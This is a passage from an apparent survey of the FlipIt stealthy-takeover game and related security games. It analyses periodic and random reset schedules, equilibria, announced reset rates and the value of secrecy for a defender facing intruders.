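If the attacker is the faster player, the same reasoning applies to the interval between two attacks, and the defender's share is f_D/(2f_A). Subtracting the cost of the moves gives the benefits:

| | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
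|---|---|---|
| f_D ≥ f_A | 1 − f_A/(2f_D) − k_D f_D | f_A/(2f_D) − k_A f_A |
| f_D ≤ f_A | f_D/(2f_A) − k_D f_D | 1 − f_D/(2f_A) − k_A f_A |

### The best response to a given rate

An attacker that moves no faster than the defender has a benefit of f_A × (1/(2f_D) − k_A). Each attack wins half a reset interval on average and costs k_A, however many attacks there are. The attacker's best response therefore depends on how the reset interval compares with twice the cost of an attack:

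- If resets are more frequent than 1/(2k_A), every attack costs more than it wins. Attacking faster than the defender resets only adds to the loss, so the attacker drops out.
- If f_D is exactly 1/(2k_A), every attack pays for itself. The attacker gets 0 at any rate from 0 up to f_D.
- If resets are less frequent than 1/(2k_A), every attack makes a profit, and the attacker speeds up at least until it matches the defender.

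In the last case, the attacker gains from attacking faster up to a point, but with diminishing returns, because more of its attacks hit a system it already controls. Its benefit is 1 − f_D/(2f_A) − k_A f_A. Setting the derivative with respect to f_A to zero gives f_D/(2f_A²) = k_A, so the best rate is f_A = √(f_D/(2k_A)).

For example, suppose an attack costs 1.5. The attacker drops out if the defender resets more often than once every 3 days. If the defender resets only every 12 days, the attacker's best rate is √(1/36) = 1/6, or one attack every 6 days. The attacker then controls the resource three quarters of the time and spends 1.5/6 = 0.25 per day on attacks, for a benefit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per day.

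The defender's best responses follow the same formulas with the roles exchanged. Jiao and colleagues say they build on the periodic game partly because its benefit functions are linear, but a player's benefit is linear in its own rate only while it is the slower player, and this restriction determines the equilibrium.

### The equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's rate is a best response to the other's, and both players must move. If the attacker never moved, the defender would do best to stop resetting, and a single attack would then win the resource forever at no average cost. If only the attacker moved, it could always lower its average cost by moving less often, so it would have no best rate.

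Now suppose that both are active and one of them is slower. The slower player's benefit is proportional to its rate, so it has no reason to speed up or slow down only if each of its moves exactly pays for itself. The interval of the faster player must therefore be twice the slower player's cost. If the defender is the faster player, this means f_D = 1/(2k_A). The defender must also be content with this rate, so its own best-response formula has to produce it:

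√(f_A/(2k_D)) = 1/(2k_A), which gives f_A = k_D/(2k_A²).

The attacker's rate is then k_D/k_A times the defender's. The defender moves faster than the attacker if a reset costs it less than an attack costs the attacker, and slower if a reset costs more. If the costs are equal, both move at the same rate.

| | f_D | f_A | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k_D < k_A | 1/(2k_A) | k_D/(2k_A²) | 1 − k_D/k_A | 0 |
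| k_D = k_A | 1/(2k_D) | 1/(2k_D) | 0 | 0 |
| k_D > k_A | k_A/(2k_D²) | 1/(2k_D) | 0 | 1 − k_A/k_D |

Van Dijk and colleagues prove that these rates are equilibria. For any pair of costs there is exactly one, as Merlevede and colleagues note.

With k_D = 1 and k_A = 1.5, the defender resets every 3 days (f_D = 1/3) and the attacker attacks every 4.5 days (f_A = 2/9), so the attacker has control one third of the time. The defender's benefit is 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, and the attacker's is 1/3 − 1.5 × 2/9 = 0. If the defender reset every 2 days instead, its benefit would fall to 1 − 2/9 − 1/2, or about 0.28, and if it reset every 4 days, to about 0.31. If the attacker attacked every 2 days, its benefit would be 1 − 1/3 − 3/4, or about −0.08.

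The player with the higher cost always ends with a benefit of 0 because it is the slower player, and the slower player only breaks even on each move. To make the defender break even instead, the attacker in the example would have to attack every 2 days, but at a cost of 1.5 per attack, it would never want to attack more than once every 3 days, whatever the reset rate.

An attacker with a benefit of 0 still does damage, because it controls the system a third of the time and spends exactly what that control is worth to it. It has no reason of its own to attack every 4.5 days, since Merlevede and colleagues observe that the slower player is indifferent between all rates from 0 up to the faster player's rate. The attacker's rate is the one that gives the defender no reason to change from a reset every 3 days, just as the attack probability in the one-shot reset game was the one that made the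 defender indifferent.

Lowering the defender's reset cost has a similar effect. If k_D falls from 1 to 0.5, the defender still resets every 3 days, but the attacker slows down to one attack every 9 days. The attacker's share of control falls from one third to one sixth, and the defender's benefit rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Again the attacker has to know k_D, and van Dijk and colleagues assume that both players know both costs from the start.

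### Why the first move must be random

Suppose the defender resets every 3 days on fixed dates and the attacker knows them. The attacker strikes right after each reset and controls the system almost all the time. With k_A = 1.5, it spends 0.5 per day, so its benefit is close to 0.5. The defender spends on resets that protect almost nothing, so its benefit is about −1/3, and it would do better never to reset.

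The attacker can time its attack this way without seeing the reset, as long as it can predict the date. Fixed dates also can't be an equilibrium for both players. The defender would move its resets to just after the attacks, the attacker would move its attacks to just after the resets, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. The silent duel had the same problem when a player always fired at the same time.

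The defender can solve this problem with a single random draw that sets the time of the first move. To an attacker who learns nothing during play, the last reset is then equally likely to have happened at any time in the past 3 days. Merlevede and colleagues give Microsoft's "Patch Tuesday" as a real example of a periodic schedule, but its dates are public, so it lacks the random start on which the benefit formulas depend. Even a schedule with a random start becomes predictable once the attacker learns the date of one reset. The section on attackers who see every reset covers this problem.

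Because there is only one draw, a player's good or bad luck can also last forever. With a reset every 3 days and an attack every 4.5 days, the pattern repeats every 9 days, with two attacks in each cycle. If one attack comes u days after a reset, with u below 1.5, the other comes u + 1.5 days after a reset. Together they give the attacker (3 − u) + (1.5 − u) = 4.5 − 2u days of control per cycle. The attacker's share ranges from one sixth to one half depending on u, and the one third in the formula is the average over the possible draws.

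The range is wider still if both players have the same period, because one player may always move right after the other and hold the resource permanently. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a player can avoid this by drawing a new random phase at its 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and later square-numbered moves. The good and bad draws then average out within a single game. The new draws become rarer over time, so they hardly disturb the regular intervals.

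### Why regular intervals beat irregular ones

A defender could also vary the time between resets. In a renewal schedule, the player draws every waiting time independently from the same distribution. The exponential schedule is one example. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that a periodic schedule with a random first move gives a player a higher benefit than any other renewal schedule with the same rate, whichever renewal or periodic schedule the opponent uses. (The proof leaves out irregular schedules whose waiting times are all multiples of a fixed unit, such as a whole number of days.)

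To show the size of the advantage, the table lists the defender's share of control at the rates in the example, one reset every 3 days and one attack every 4.5 days on average.

| | Periodic attacks | Exponential attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic resets | 67% | 73% |
| Exponential resets | 48% | 60% |

The defender does better with periodic resets in both columns, and the attacker does better with periodic attacks in both rows. The costs are the same in every cell because they depend only on the rates. Switching from periodic to exponential resets against a periodic attacker lowers the defender's benefit from 0.33 to 0.15.

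The proof looks at a single moment late in the game. Let y be the time since the last reset. The defender has control if the attacker has not moved during those y days, and the probability of that falls as y grows. The defender therefore wants y to be small as often as possible, but its reset rate limits how often that can be. The probability density of y is

f_D × (probability that a waiting time is longer than y).

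This density is never more than f_D. The total probability has to be 1, so the best possible density is f_D from y = 0 to y = 1/f_D and 0 after that. Waiting times produce this density only if they all equal 1/f_D, which means the schedule is periodic.

Irregular schedules do worse because long gaps take up more time than short ones, so a randomly chosen moment is more likely to fall in a long gap. With resets exactly every 3 days, the last reset was 1.5 days ago on average. With exponentially distributed gaps that also average 3 days, it was 3 days ago on average.

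The argument assumes only one thing about the attacker's schedule, which is that the probability of no recent attack falls with time. A player can therefore discard every irregular renewal schedule without knowing what its opponent will do. Each player then only has to choose a rate, and the previous equilibrium gives both rates. However, this comparison holds the opponent's schedule fixed. An attacker who learns which kind of schedule the defender uses may change its rate in response, which can reverse the ranking, as the section on announced reset rates explains.

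### How far the equilibrium extends

The equilibrium proof covers only players who both use periodic schedules and choose their rates. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* notes that van Dijk and colleagues give a full Nash analysis only for this case. Their result on renewal schedules implies that the equilibrium still holds if a player may switch to an irregular renewal schedule. If a player could gain by switching, it could gain even more with a periodic schedule of the same rate, and the equilibrium already rules that out.

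Many schedules are neither periodic nor renewal schedules. A defender might alternate between short and long intervals, reset more often in some months than in others, or wait longer after a short interval. Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing* that a strategy can be any probability distribution over sequences of times, and that a useful analysis must be limited to reasonable subclasses. Van Dijk and colleagues left open whether periodic schedules remain dominant when players can use any schedule that needs no feedback.

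The equilibrium itself meets a weaker condition, that neither player can gain by switching to another schedule while the opponent stays periodic. In the example, the attacker can't tell how long ago the last reset was, so whenever it attacks, the next reset is 1.5 days away on average. An attack therefore wins at most 1.5 days of control and costs 1.5, so no schedule of attacks, however irregular, can have a benefit above 0.

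The defender faces one attack every 4.5 days. If it waits g days between two resets, with g no more than 4.5, the attacker has control for g²/9 of those days on average. After paying 1 for the reset, the defender is left with

g − g²/9 − 1 = g/3 − (g/3 − 1)².

The squared term is never negative, so the defender earns at most a third of a day per day, and only earns that much if g = 3. If it waits longer than 4.5 days, it earns 1.25 days in total, which is also less than a third of the waiting time. Mixing intervals can't do better than the best single interval, so the defender's benefit can't exceed 1/3. The same steps work for any pair of costs.

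The periodic equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium when both players can choose any schedule that uses no feedback. This does not show that periodic play is dominant, because a different schedule might do better against an opponent who is not periodic. There may also be other equilibria among irregular schedules. The periodic equilibrium also depends on the attacker learning nothing during play. An attacker who knows the date of one reset can strike right after the next one and gain almost 3 days of control for a cost of 1.5.

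## When the defender announces how often it will reset

A defender with a periodic schedule has to hide the dates of its resets, but not necessarily how often they happen. Van Dijk and colleagues also solve a version of periodic *FlipIt* in which the defender fixes its reset rate first, and the attacker learns this rate but not the dates before choosing its own rate. The defender commits to an announced rate, so the solution is a leader-follower equilibrium. Both players still move at regular intervals with a random start and learn nothing during play.

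### Tolerating the attacker or deterring it

An attacker that knows the reset rate f_D drops out if f_D is above 1/(2k_A) and otherwise attacks at the rate √(f_D/(2k_A)), as in the previous section. In the Nash equilibrium, the defender takes the attack rate as given, but a defender that announces its rate can work out how the attacker will respond, which leaves it two options.

It can reset slowly and tolerate the attacks. The attacker is then the faster player, and the defender's benefit is f_D/(2f_A) − k_D f_D. With the attacker's response in place of f_A, this becomes

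√(k_A f_D/2) − k_D f_D.

Setting the derivative to zero gives f_D = k_A/(8k_D²). The attacker responds with the rate 1/(4k_D), and the defender's benefit is k_A/(8k_D).

Alternatively, the defender can reset just often enough to make the attacker drop out, which takes a rate slightly above 1/(2k_A). The defender then controls the system all the time, and its benefit after subtracting the cost of resets is just below 1 − k_D/(2k_A). At a rate of exactly 1/(2k_A), the attacker is indifferent between playing and dropping out, and the defender gets the full 1 − k_D/(2k_A) only if the attacker drops out.

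The two options are equally good when k_A/(8k_D) = 1 − k_D/(2k_A). If x is the cost ratio k_A/k_D, this becomes x² − 8x + 4 = 0, so x = 4 − √12, or about 0.54. (The other solution, about 7.5, is invalid because the formula for tolerating attacks holds only up to x = 2.) The defender should deter the attacker if an attack costs more than about 0.54 times as much as a reset.

If the attacker knows only the defender's reset rate, a theorem by van Dijk and colleagues shows that deterrence can benefit the defender even when a reset costs as much as an attack. The defender's benefit is then almost 1/2, and deterrence remains the better option until a reset costs nearly 1.9 times as much as an attack. Their introduction says that deterrence benefits the defender only if its moves cost much less than the attacker's, which is a reasonable warning about attackers who see resets.

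The switch between the two options is abrupt. Suppose a reset costs 1. If the cost of an attack rises from 0.53 to 0.54, the best announcement changes from one reset every 15 days to one every 1.1 days. The attacker's benefit drops from 0.73 to 0, while the defender's hardly changes.

### What the announcement changes

The table compares the two equilibria for three attack costs, with a reset cost of 1.

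| Attack cost | Announced? | Resets | Attacks | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | every 3 days | every 4.5 days | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Yes | slightly more often than every 3 days | none | almost 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | No | every 2.5 days | every 2 days | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | Yes | slightly more often than every 1.6 days | none | almost 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.5 | No | every 4 days | every 2 days | 0 | 1/2 |
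| 0.5 | Yes | every 16 days | every 4 days | 1/16 | 3/4 |

At an attack cost of 1.5, the defender resets at almost the same rate whether or not it announces that rate. Without the announcement, the attacker breaks even on each attack and controls the system a third of the time. If the defender announces the rate, any attack would be slightly unprofitable, so the attacker stays away and the defender gains that third of the time, much as in the one-shot reset game.

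When the attack cost is 0.8, the defender's moves cost more than the attacker's, and its payoff in the Nash equilibrium is zero. To deter the attacker, the defender has to reset about 56 percent more often than in that equilibrium, but the benefit outweighs the added cost.

At an attack cost of 0.5, the defender would have to reset every day to deter the attacker, which would use up the whole value of the system. The defender does better by resetting less often, and the attacker then attacks less often too. The defender controls the system 1/8 of the time instead of 1/4, but spends 1/16 per day instead of 1/4. The attacker controls it 7/8 of the time instead of 3/4, and spends 1/8 per day instead of 1/4. Both players gain because they spend less on undoing each other's moves, though an organization that mainly wants to keep intruders out would hardly consider this an improvement.

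The defender gains in all three cases. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that a leader in any game can't do worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because it can always announce its Nash strategy. This assumes that an indifferent follower responds as the leader prefers.

### A promise the defender would like to break

The attacker can't drop out in a Nash equilibrium, because a defender that faced no attacks would stop resetting. At an attack cost of 1.5, quietly stopping would raise the defender's benefit from almost 2/3 to 1. Without a binding announcement, the players therefore return to one attack every 4.5 days.

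At an attack cost of 0.5, the defender is tempted to reset more often than it announced, rather than less often, so a promise to reset rarely has to be as binding as a promise to reset often. The attacker strikes every 4 days because it expects a reset only every 16 days. Against that attack rate, the defender would do best to reset every 2.8 days, which would raise its benefit from 0.06 to 0.29.

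In the model, an attacker that has dropped out never learns whether the defender kept its promise, so something outside the game has to make the promise credible. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the standard justification in security applications. The defender acts every day and the attacker can watch for a long time before acting, so the defender can build a reputation for a particular mix of actions.

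That justification is awkward for periodic resets because an attacker who watches them closely enough to measure their rate may also learn their dates. The defender would need a way to prove the rate without revealing the dates, such as an auditor who confirms only the number of resets per year.

The defender also needs a good estimate of the attacker's cost. If the defender overestimates this cost slightly, it might announce a reset every 3.1 days when only intervals below 3 days deter the attacker. The attacker then attacks about every 3.05 days and controls the system half the time. The defender's benefit is 0.17, well below the 1/3 it would get without an announcement. A reset every 2.5 days would deter every attacker with a cost above 1.25 and still give the defender a benefit of 0.6. The defender should therefore reset somewhat more often than its estimate requires, because resetting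 slightly too rarely lowers its benefit much more than resetting slightly too often.

### Announcing an irregular schedule

The advantage of periodic over exponential resets is certain only if the attacker doesn't adjust its rate to the kind of schedule it faces.

At an attack cost of 0.5, the best exponential schedule also resets about every 16 days on average. The attacker responds by attacking every 4.4 days instead of every 4. This gives the defender a benefit of 0.0626, compared with 0.0625 for periodic resets, so the ranking reverses, but by a negligible amount.

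Van Dijk and colleagues report a much wider reversal, for all attack costs below twice the reset cost, but their own formulas don't support it. With equal costs, the best exponential schedule gives the defender a payoff of 0.126 and the best periodic one almost 0.5. Leaving deterrence out of the comparison in that range would explain their result, because a periodic defender that tolerates attacks gets only 0.125. With deterrence included, exponential resets do better only if an attack costs less than about 0.54 times as much as a reset.

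Above that point, periodic resets are clearly better because they deter the attacker with half as many resets. After an attack at a random moment, the next periodic reset is half an interval away on average, while the next exponential reset is a full average interval away. At an attack cost of 1.5, an exponential schedule needs a reset every 1.5 days on average to keep the attacker out, which leaves the defender a payoff of only 1/3.

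### If the defender doesn't know whether the attacker is informed

At an attack cost of 1.5, the defender can reset slightly more often than every 3 days without knowing whether the attacker has heard the announcement. If the attacker knows the rate with probability p and otherwise keeps to its Nash rate, the defender's expected benefit is about 1/3 + p/3. Whenever an attack costs at least as much as a reset, the best rate to announce is practically the defender's Nash rate, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker has heard it.

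If attacks cost less than resets, the two rates differ. At an attack cost of 0.8, a defender that resets every 1.6 days earns 0.375 against an informed attacker, but −0.025 against an uninformed one that keeps attacking every 2 days. Because the possible loss is small compared with the possible gain, deterrence is worth trying if there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the attacker is informed.

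Korzhyk and colleagues ask when a leader's best strategy is also a Nash strategy in security games, where a defender divides its guards among several targets. Guarding a target makes an attack on it better for the defender and worse for the attacker, but the payoffs can otherwise take any values. If the attacker strikes only one target, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the highest payoff the attacker can get. Each of these forms an equilibrium with every one of the attacker's Nash strategies, so the defender can't choose the wrong one.

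The best strategy for the defender to commit to is one of these Nash strategies if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Suppose the defender's best strategy left the attacker with a better payoff than necessary. The defender could guard all of the attacker's favorite targets slightly more, in proportions that keep them its favorites. The attacker would strike the same targets and find them better guarded, so the original strategy can't have been the best. This argument works only if the defender can adjust the coverage of each target separately.

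Police at Los Angeles International Airport meet the condition because each checkpoint or dog team covers one place, but US air marshals don't, because they have to fly complete round trips. Korzhyk and colleagues construct an example with one guard and two possible trips, one covering targets 1 and 2 and the other targets 3 and 4. If the attacker chooses target 1, the defender gets 10 if the guard is there and 9 if not. For target 2, the defender gets −2 if the guard is there and −3 if not. The attacker never prefers to attack target 3 or 4.

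A defender who leads sends the guard on each trip half the time. This makes targets 1 and 2 equally attractive to the attacker, who picks target 1 by the usual tie-breaking convention, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker can't see the strategy, the defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, so the guard always takes the first trip. The attacker then prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2.

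Even with flexible guards, the result fails if the attacker can strike several targets at once. In another of their examples, an attacker strikes two of three targets and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 if target 1 is struck, or 10 if the guard is there. It loses 3 for each of the other targets struck, or nothing if the guard is there. A defender that commits first guards target 1 two thirds of the time, just often enough to make the attacker strike the other two targets, and loses 5 on average. If the attacker can't see how often each target is guarded, it always strikes target 1. A guard there would save only 1, so the defender leaves target 1 unguarded and loses 12.5 on average. As with resets that keep an attacker away in *FlipIt*, guarding target 1 is worthwhile only if the attacker knows about it.

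Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many settings to find out how common such exceptions are. With a single strike and inflexible guards, the leader's strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 percent of the games, and the exceptions disappeared as the number of possible trips grew. With two or three strikes, exceptions were common.

### Imperfect observation

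The attacker may also get a slightly wrong picture of what the defender does. Bagwell's objection is that even a small error can destroy the value of commitment. This can happen in the two-by-two game by Korzhyk and colleagues from the first section, shown here with the leader's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. When both players move at once, the leader therefore chooses Top, the follower chooses Left, and the leader gets 1. If the follower can see the leader's choice before moving, the leader can get 2 by choosing Bottom, because the follower then responds with Right.

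Now suppose that the follower sees the wrong choice 1 percent of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader has chosen Bottom, it will treat seeing Top as an error and still choose Right. But then the leader does better by choosing Top, for a payoff of 3. So the leader can't choose Bottom with certainty in any equilibrium, however rare the errors are. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium outcome is that of the simultaneous game.

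The reply by van Damme and Hurkens depends on mixed strategies. Suppose the leader chooses Top 1 percent of the time. A sighting of Top is then equally likely to be correct or an error, so the follower is indifferent and may choose Left. If the follower chooses Left after about 51 percent of these sightings and Right in all other cases, the leader gets 1.99 from either action and has no reason to deviate. The errors reduce the leader's payoff by only 0.01. However, the simultaneous outcome is still an equilibrium, so the players may end up there instead.

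The same problem can affect a reputation for frequent resets. An attacker that is completely convinced of the defender's reset rate will attribute a low number of resets to chance, so the defender can skip some. The attacker's observations give the defender a reason to keep resetting only if the attacker has some doubt about the rate.

In other cases the attacker sees some of the defender's choices clearly and others not at all. Conitzer assumes that outsiders can't distinguish certain actions from each other. The leader can then build a reputation for how often it chooses from each group of similar-looking actions, but within a group it will always choose what is best for itself. His example has four actions for the leader and two for the follower:

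| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader chooses a, the follower responds with B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader can choose a and b with equal probability. The follower is then willing to choose A, and the leader gets 6.5.

If outsiders can't tell a from b, or c from d, nobody will believe a promise to play b, because a looks the same and always gives the leader a higher payoff. The leader can still promise to play either c or d half the time. It will choose d over c only if the follower plays B at least half the time. In the best solution, the leader plays a and d equally often, the follower plays A and B equally often, and the leader gets 3.5. Conitzer proves that finding the leader's best strategy is NP-hard in general, even if each group of indistinguishable actions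 contains only two.

This distinction matters for resets that have several parts. Anyone can see when a website starts using a new certificate, but not whether the administrator also reinstalled the server. The administrator can build a reputation for renewing the certificate on time. But by Conitzer's argument, outsiders should expect the administrator to reinstall the server only if doing so is worthwhile even when they don't know about it.

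### When secrecy is better

A defender may also have private information that is worth more if it stays hidden. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues consider a police station that has one or two patrol units, with equal probability. The police lose 12 if an attack succeeds in district A or B and 2 if it succeeds in district C, and the attacker gains the same amount. A patrol in the attacked district prevents the loss.

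If the police reveal their strength and their patrol probabilities, a station with two units covers A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. The attacker then expects 1.5 from any district, so the police lose 1.5. If a station with two units always hides one, the attacker can't tell it from a station with one unit. The attacker chooses A or B, because a station with one unit can cover each of them only half the time. The station with two units covers both, so it loses nothing.

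Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games of this kind, secrecy is always at least as good for the defender as public commitment. But commitment is better if the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in district C. The stronger station can announce the same probabilities as before, and the attacker, who is indifferent, goes to C. The station then gets 8/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 0.5, compared with 0 under secrecy.

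*FlipIt* is not zero-sum, because the two players' benefits add up to 1 minus their combined move costs. An announced rate can therefore help the defender without hurting the attacker. At an attack cost of 1.5, the attacker loses its third of the time in control but saves the same amount in attack costs.

A defender that announces its probabilities should still hide what it actually does, as in the one-shot reset game. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, study a follower who knows the leader's probabilities exactly and also gets a noisy signal of its actual choice. They prove that an equilibrium always exists, and that the leader does no better than in the Nash equilibrium and no worse than if the follower saw its choice perfectly. For example, suppose a coin toss decides which of two equally valuable targets a single guard protects. The attacker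 finds the unguarded target half the time without a signal, 75 percent of the time if its signal is right that often, and always if it can see the guard.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares attackers with full, partial and no knowledge of the defense. An intruder is already inside a network and moves step by step toward a critical machine. The defender returns at random times to place a limited number of detectors and receives no alert before choosing the next placement. A fully informed attacker sees where the detectors are, a partly informed one has beliefs about them that the defender can influence with planted leaks, and an uninformed one considers every placement equally likely.

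In a small example, the defender has one detector and four places to put it. Two short routes pass one place each, and a long route passes the other two. If the route is unguarded, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.80 on a short route and 0.35 on the long one. An informed attacker can see the detector, so it takes an unguarded short route and succeeds with probability 0.80. If the attacker can't see the detector and all four placements are equally likely, its chance on a short route is 3/4 × 0.80 = 0.60.

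Kouam and Rass let the defender choose only definite placements, because they consider random ones hard to implement in practice. The difference between 0.80 and 0.60 therefore does not measure what the defender loses by announcing a mixed strategy. If the defender tossed a coin between the two short routes and announced only the odds, the attacker would succeed with probability at most 0.40.

Kouam and Rass also test their method on models of real systems, assuming that detectors never fail. The MiR100, a mobile industrial robot, has few attack routes, and many of them pass through the same point, so the best placement of detectors is the same for all three kinds of attacker. With five detectors, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.025, compared with 0.167 if the defender just guards the shortest routes.

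Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application, has many parallel routes, so the best placement of detectors depends on what the attacker knows. Optimized placement reduces the attacker's chance of success from about 0.375 with one detector to 0.09 with five, while guarding the shortest routes with five detectors leaves it at 0.275. A defender should therefore check whether the attacker has more than one good route before trying to hide the detectors, because otherwise knowing where they are would hardly help the attacker.

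## When the attacker sees every reset

Even when the defender cannot see an intrusion, the attacker can usually tell when the defender resets. As van Dijk and colleagues point out, a thief with a stolen password learns of a reset by trying to log in, although the owner learns nothing from the reset. An eavesdropper with a stolen decryption key also notices a new key, because intercepted messages no longer decrypt. The attacker's advantage is smaller with a stolen signing key, which is used to prove who wrote a message. The thief learns of a new key only by seeing a signature made with it, and a forged message may reveal the theft.

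The defender can still schedule all its resets in advance, but the attacker's strategy is now a set of rules that depend on the resets it has seen. Each reset gives the attacker information about the defender's schedule, so the schedule has to stay unpredictable even to someone who has watched it from the start.

### Regular resets

Van Dijk and colleagues study a last-move attacker, which learns the exact time of the latest reset whenever it attacks. It learns nothing between attacks, but against a periodic schedule it soon knows the interval and the date of one reset. It can then strike right after every later reset and control the system practically all the time. The defender's benefit is then −k_D f_D, and the attacker's is 1 − k_A f_D.

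A periodic defender can prevent this only by resetting so often that a whole interval of control is worth less than an attack costs, which requires a rate f_D above 1/k_A. This is twice the rate that deters an attacker who doesn't know the reset dates, because an attack right after a reset gains a whole interval of control instead of an average of half. Once the attacker stops attacking, the defender's benefit is just below 1 − k_D/k_A. If a reset costs at least as much as an attack, a periodic defender can't do better than never resetting.

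With k_D = 1 and k_A = 1.5, resetting at intervals just under 1.5 days deters the attacker and gives the defender a benefit of almost 1/3, half of what it gets if it announces its rate and can hide its dates. But if the defender resets every 1.6 days, attacking becomes worthwhile again, the defender loses almost all control, and its benefit falls to about −0.63.

### Resets at a constant random rate

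An exponential schedule removes the pattern. The chance of a reset in the next hour is always the same, however long ago the last one was. The probability that no reset happens within t days is e^(−f_D t), and after s days without a reset, the probability of another t days without one is

e^(−f_D (s + t)) / e^(−f_D s) = e^(−f_D t).

Whether an attacker learns that the last reset was five minutes ago or five days ago, the expected wait for the next one is the same. Kouam and Rass use the same timing for a defender who moves detectors around a network, so an intruder who has found the detectors still can't tell how long they will stay in place.

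Because the attacker is in the same position after every attack, it should wait the same amount of time before attacking again. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best strategy is either to attack at regular intervals or to drop out. Either way, it ignores everything it learns about when resets happen.

To find the best interval δ, write x for f_D δ, the average number of resets between two attacks. The attacker still has control t days after an attack with probability e^(−f_D t). Its benefit per day is therefore

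(1 − e^(−x))/x − k_A/δ.

Waiting a little longer before the next attack raises this average as long as the probability of still having control, e^(−x), is higher than the average itself. At the best interval the two are equal, which gives

e^(−x) (1 + x) = 1 − k_A f_D.

The attacker's benefit is then e^(−x). If f_D is 1/k_A or higher, the next reset comes after k_A days or less on average, so no attack yields a net gain and the equation has no solution.

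The attacker can estimate f_D from the resets it sees, so the defender should choose this rate with the attacker's response in mind, as a leader would. Its benefit is

1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x − k_D f_D.

If the defender tolerates attacks, its best reset rate satisfies k_D/k_A = (e^x − 1 − x)/x³. When this equation has two solutions, the smaller x is the right one. If the defender resets at the rate 1/k_A, the attacker drops out and the defender's benefit is 1 − k_D/k_A. Van Dijk and colleagues find that deterrence is better if k_D is below 0.854 k_A, though the threshold is 0.851 without their intermediate rounding. The table shows the results for a reset cost of 1.

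| Attack cost | Resets, on average | Attacks | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit | Defender's best benefit with periodic resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | every 16 days | every 4.4 days | 0.063 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1 | every 7.7 days | every 4.8 days | 0.126 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 1.5 | every 1.5 days | none | 1/3 | 0 | almost 1/3 |

With exponential resets, the defender gets the same payoff as it would against an attacker who knows only its reset rate, so the attacker gains nothing by seeing the resets. But at an attack cost of 1.5, exponential resets are hardly better than fast periodic ones. Their advantage is greatest when deterrence is too expensive or when the defender misjudges the attacker.

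Suppose the defender resets every 1.5 days on average because it believes an attack costs 1.5, when the true cost is 1.4. If the resets are periodic, the attacker strikes after each one and the defender's benefit is −0.67. If the intervals between resets are exponentially distributed, the attacker strikes only every 6.6 days and controls the system 22 percent of the time, so the defender's benefit is 0.11.

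### A fixed pause before the random wait

An exponential schedule sometimes produces two resets in quick succession, and the second is usually wasted because the attacker hasn't struck in between. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore also test a delayed-exponential schedule, in which the defender waits a fixed time after each reset, then a further random time drawn from an exponential distribution.

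If the attacker learns that the pause after the last reset isn't over, it knows that it is safe until the pause ends. Its best strategy is to wait until the pause ends, and then wait the same fixed time it would have waited if it had struck after the pause. Both players move less often, which lowers their costs.

Van Dijk and colleagues have no formula for the benefits, so they simulated the game. Time advanced in whole units, each game lasted 100,000 units, and they averaged the benefits over ten runs. A reset cost 5 units in all but one setting, where it cost 10. For each attack cost they searched for the defender's best combination of pause and random rate, and for each combination they searched for the attacker's best waiting time. The table gives some results, with pauses converted to days for a reset cost of 1.

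| Attack cost / reset cost | Best pause | Defender's benefit, delayed exponential | Defender's benefit, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 days | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.8 days | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 days | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 1.6 days | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.4 days | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4.8 days | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The gain is largest where deterrence is only just worthwhile for the defender. At a cost ratio of 1.5, the defender pauses for 1.6 days and then waits another 1.1 days on average. It therefore resets every 2.7 days on average instead of every 1.5, and the simulated attacker still drops out.

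That result would not quite hold in continuous time. With these settings, the next reset after a randomly chosen moment is 1.58 days away on average, so an attack with a cost of 1.5 would still make a small profit. This profit probably doesn't appear in the simulation because time there moves in whole units, each equal to a fifth of a day here. The idea does work if the defender shortens the pause to 1.2 days and keeps the same random wait. No attack can then win more than 1.5 days on average, whatever the attacker has learned, so the attacker drops out and the defender's benefit is 0.57.

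The defender can't improve on this by much if it wants to keep the attacker out with independently drawn waiting times. An attack at a random moment wins at least half the average interval, so the average interval can't be longer than 3 days, and the defender's benefit can't exceed 2/3.

Nobody has proved which schedule is best against a last-move attacker, or even that a single best one exists. The simulations show only that the exponential schedule isn't the best. If deterrence isn't worthwhile for the defender, even the 2/3 limit is little guide to how much a better schedule could gain.

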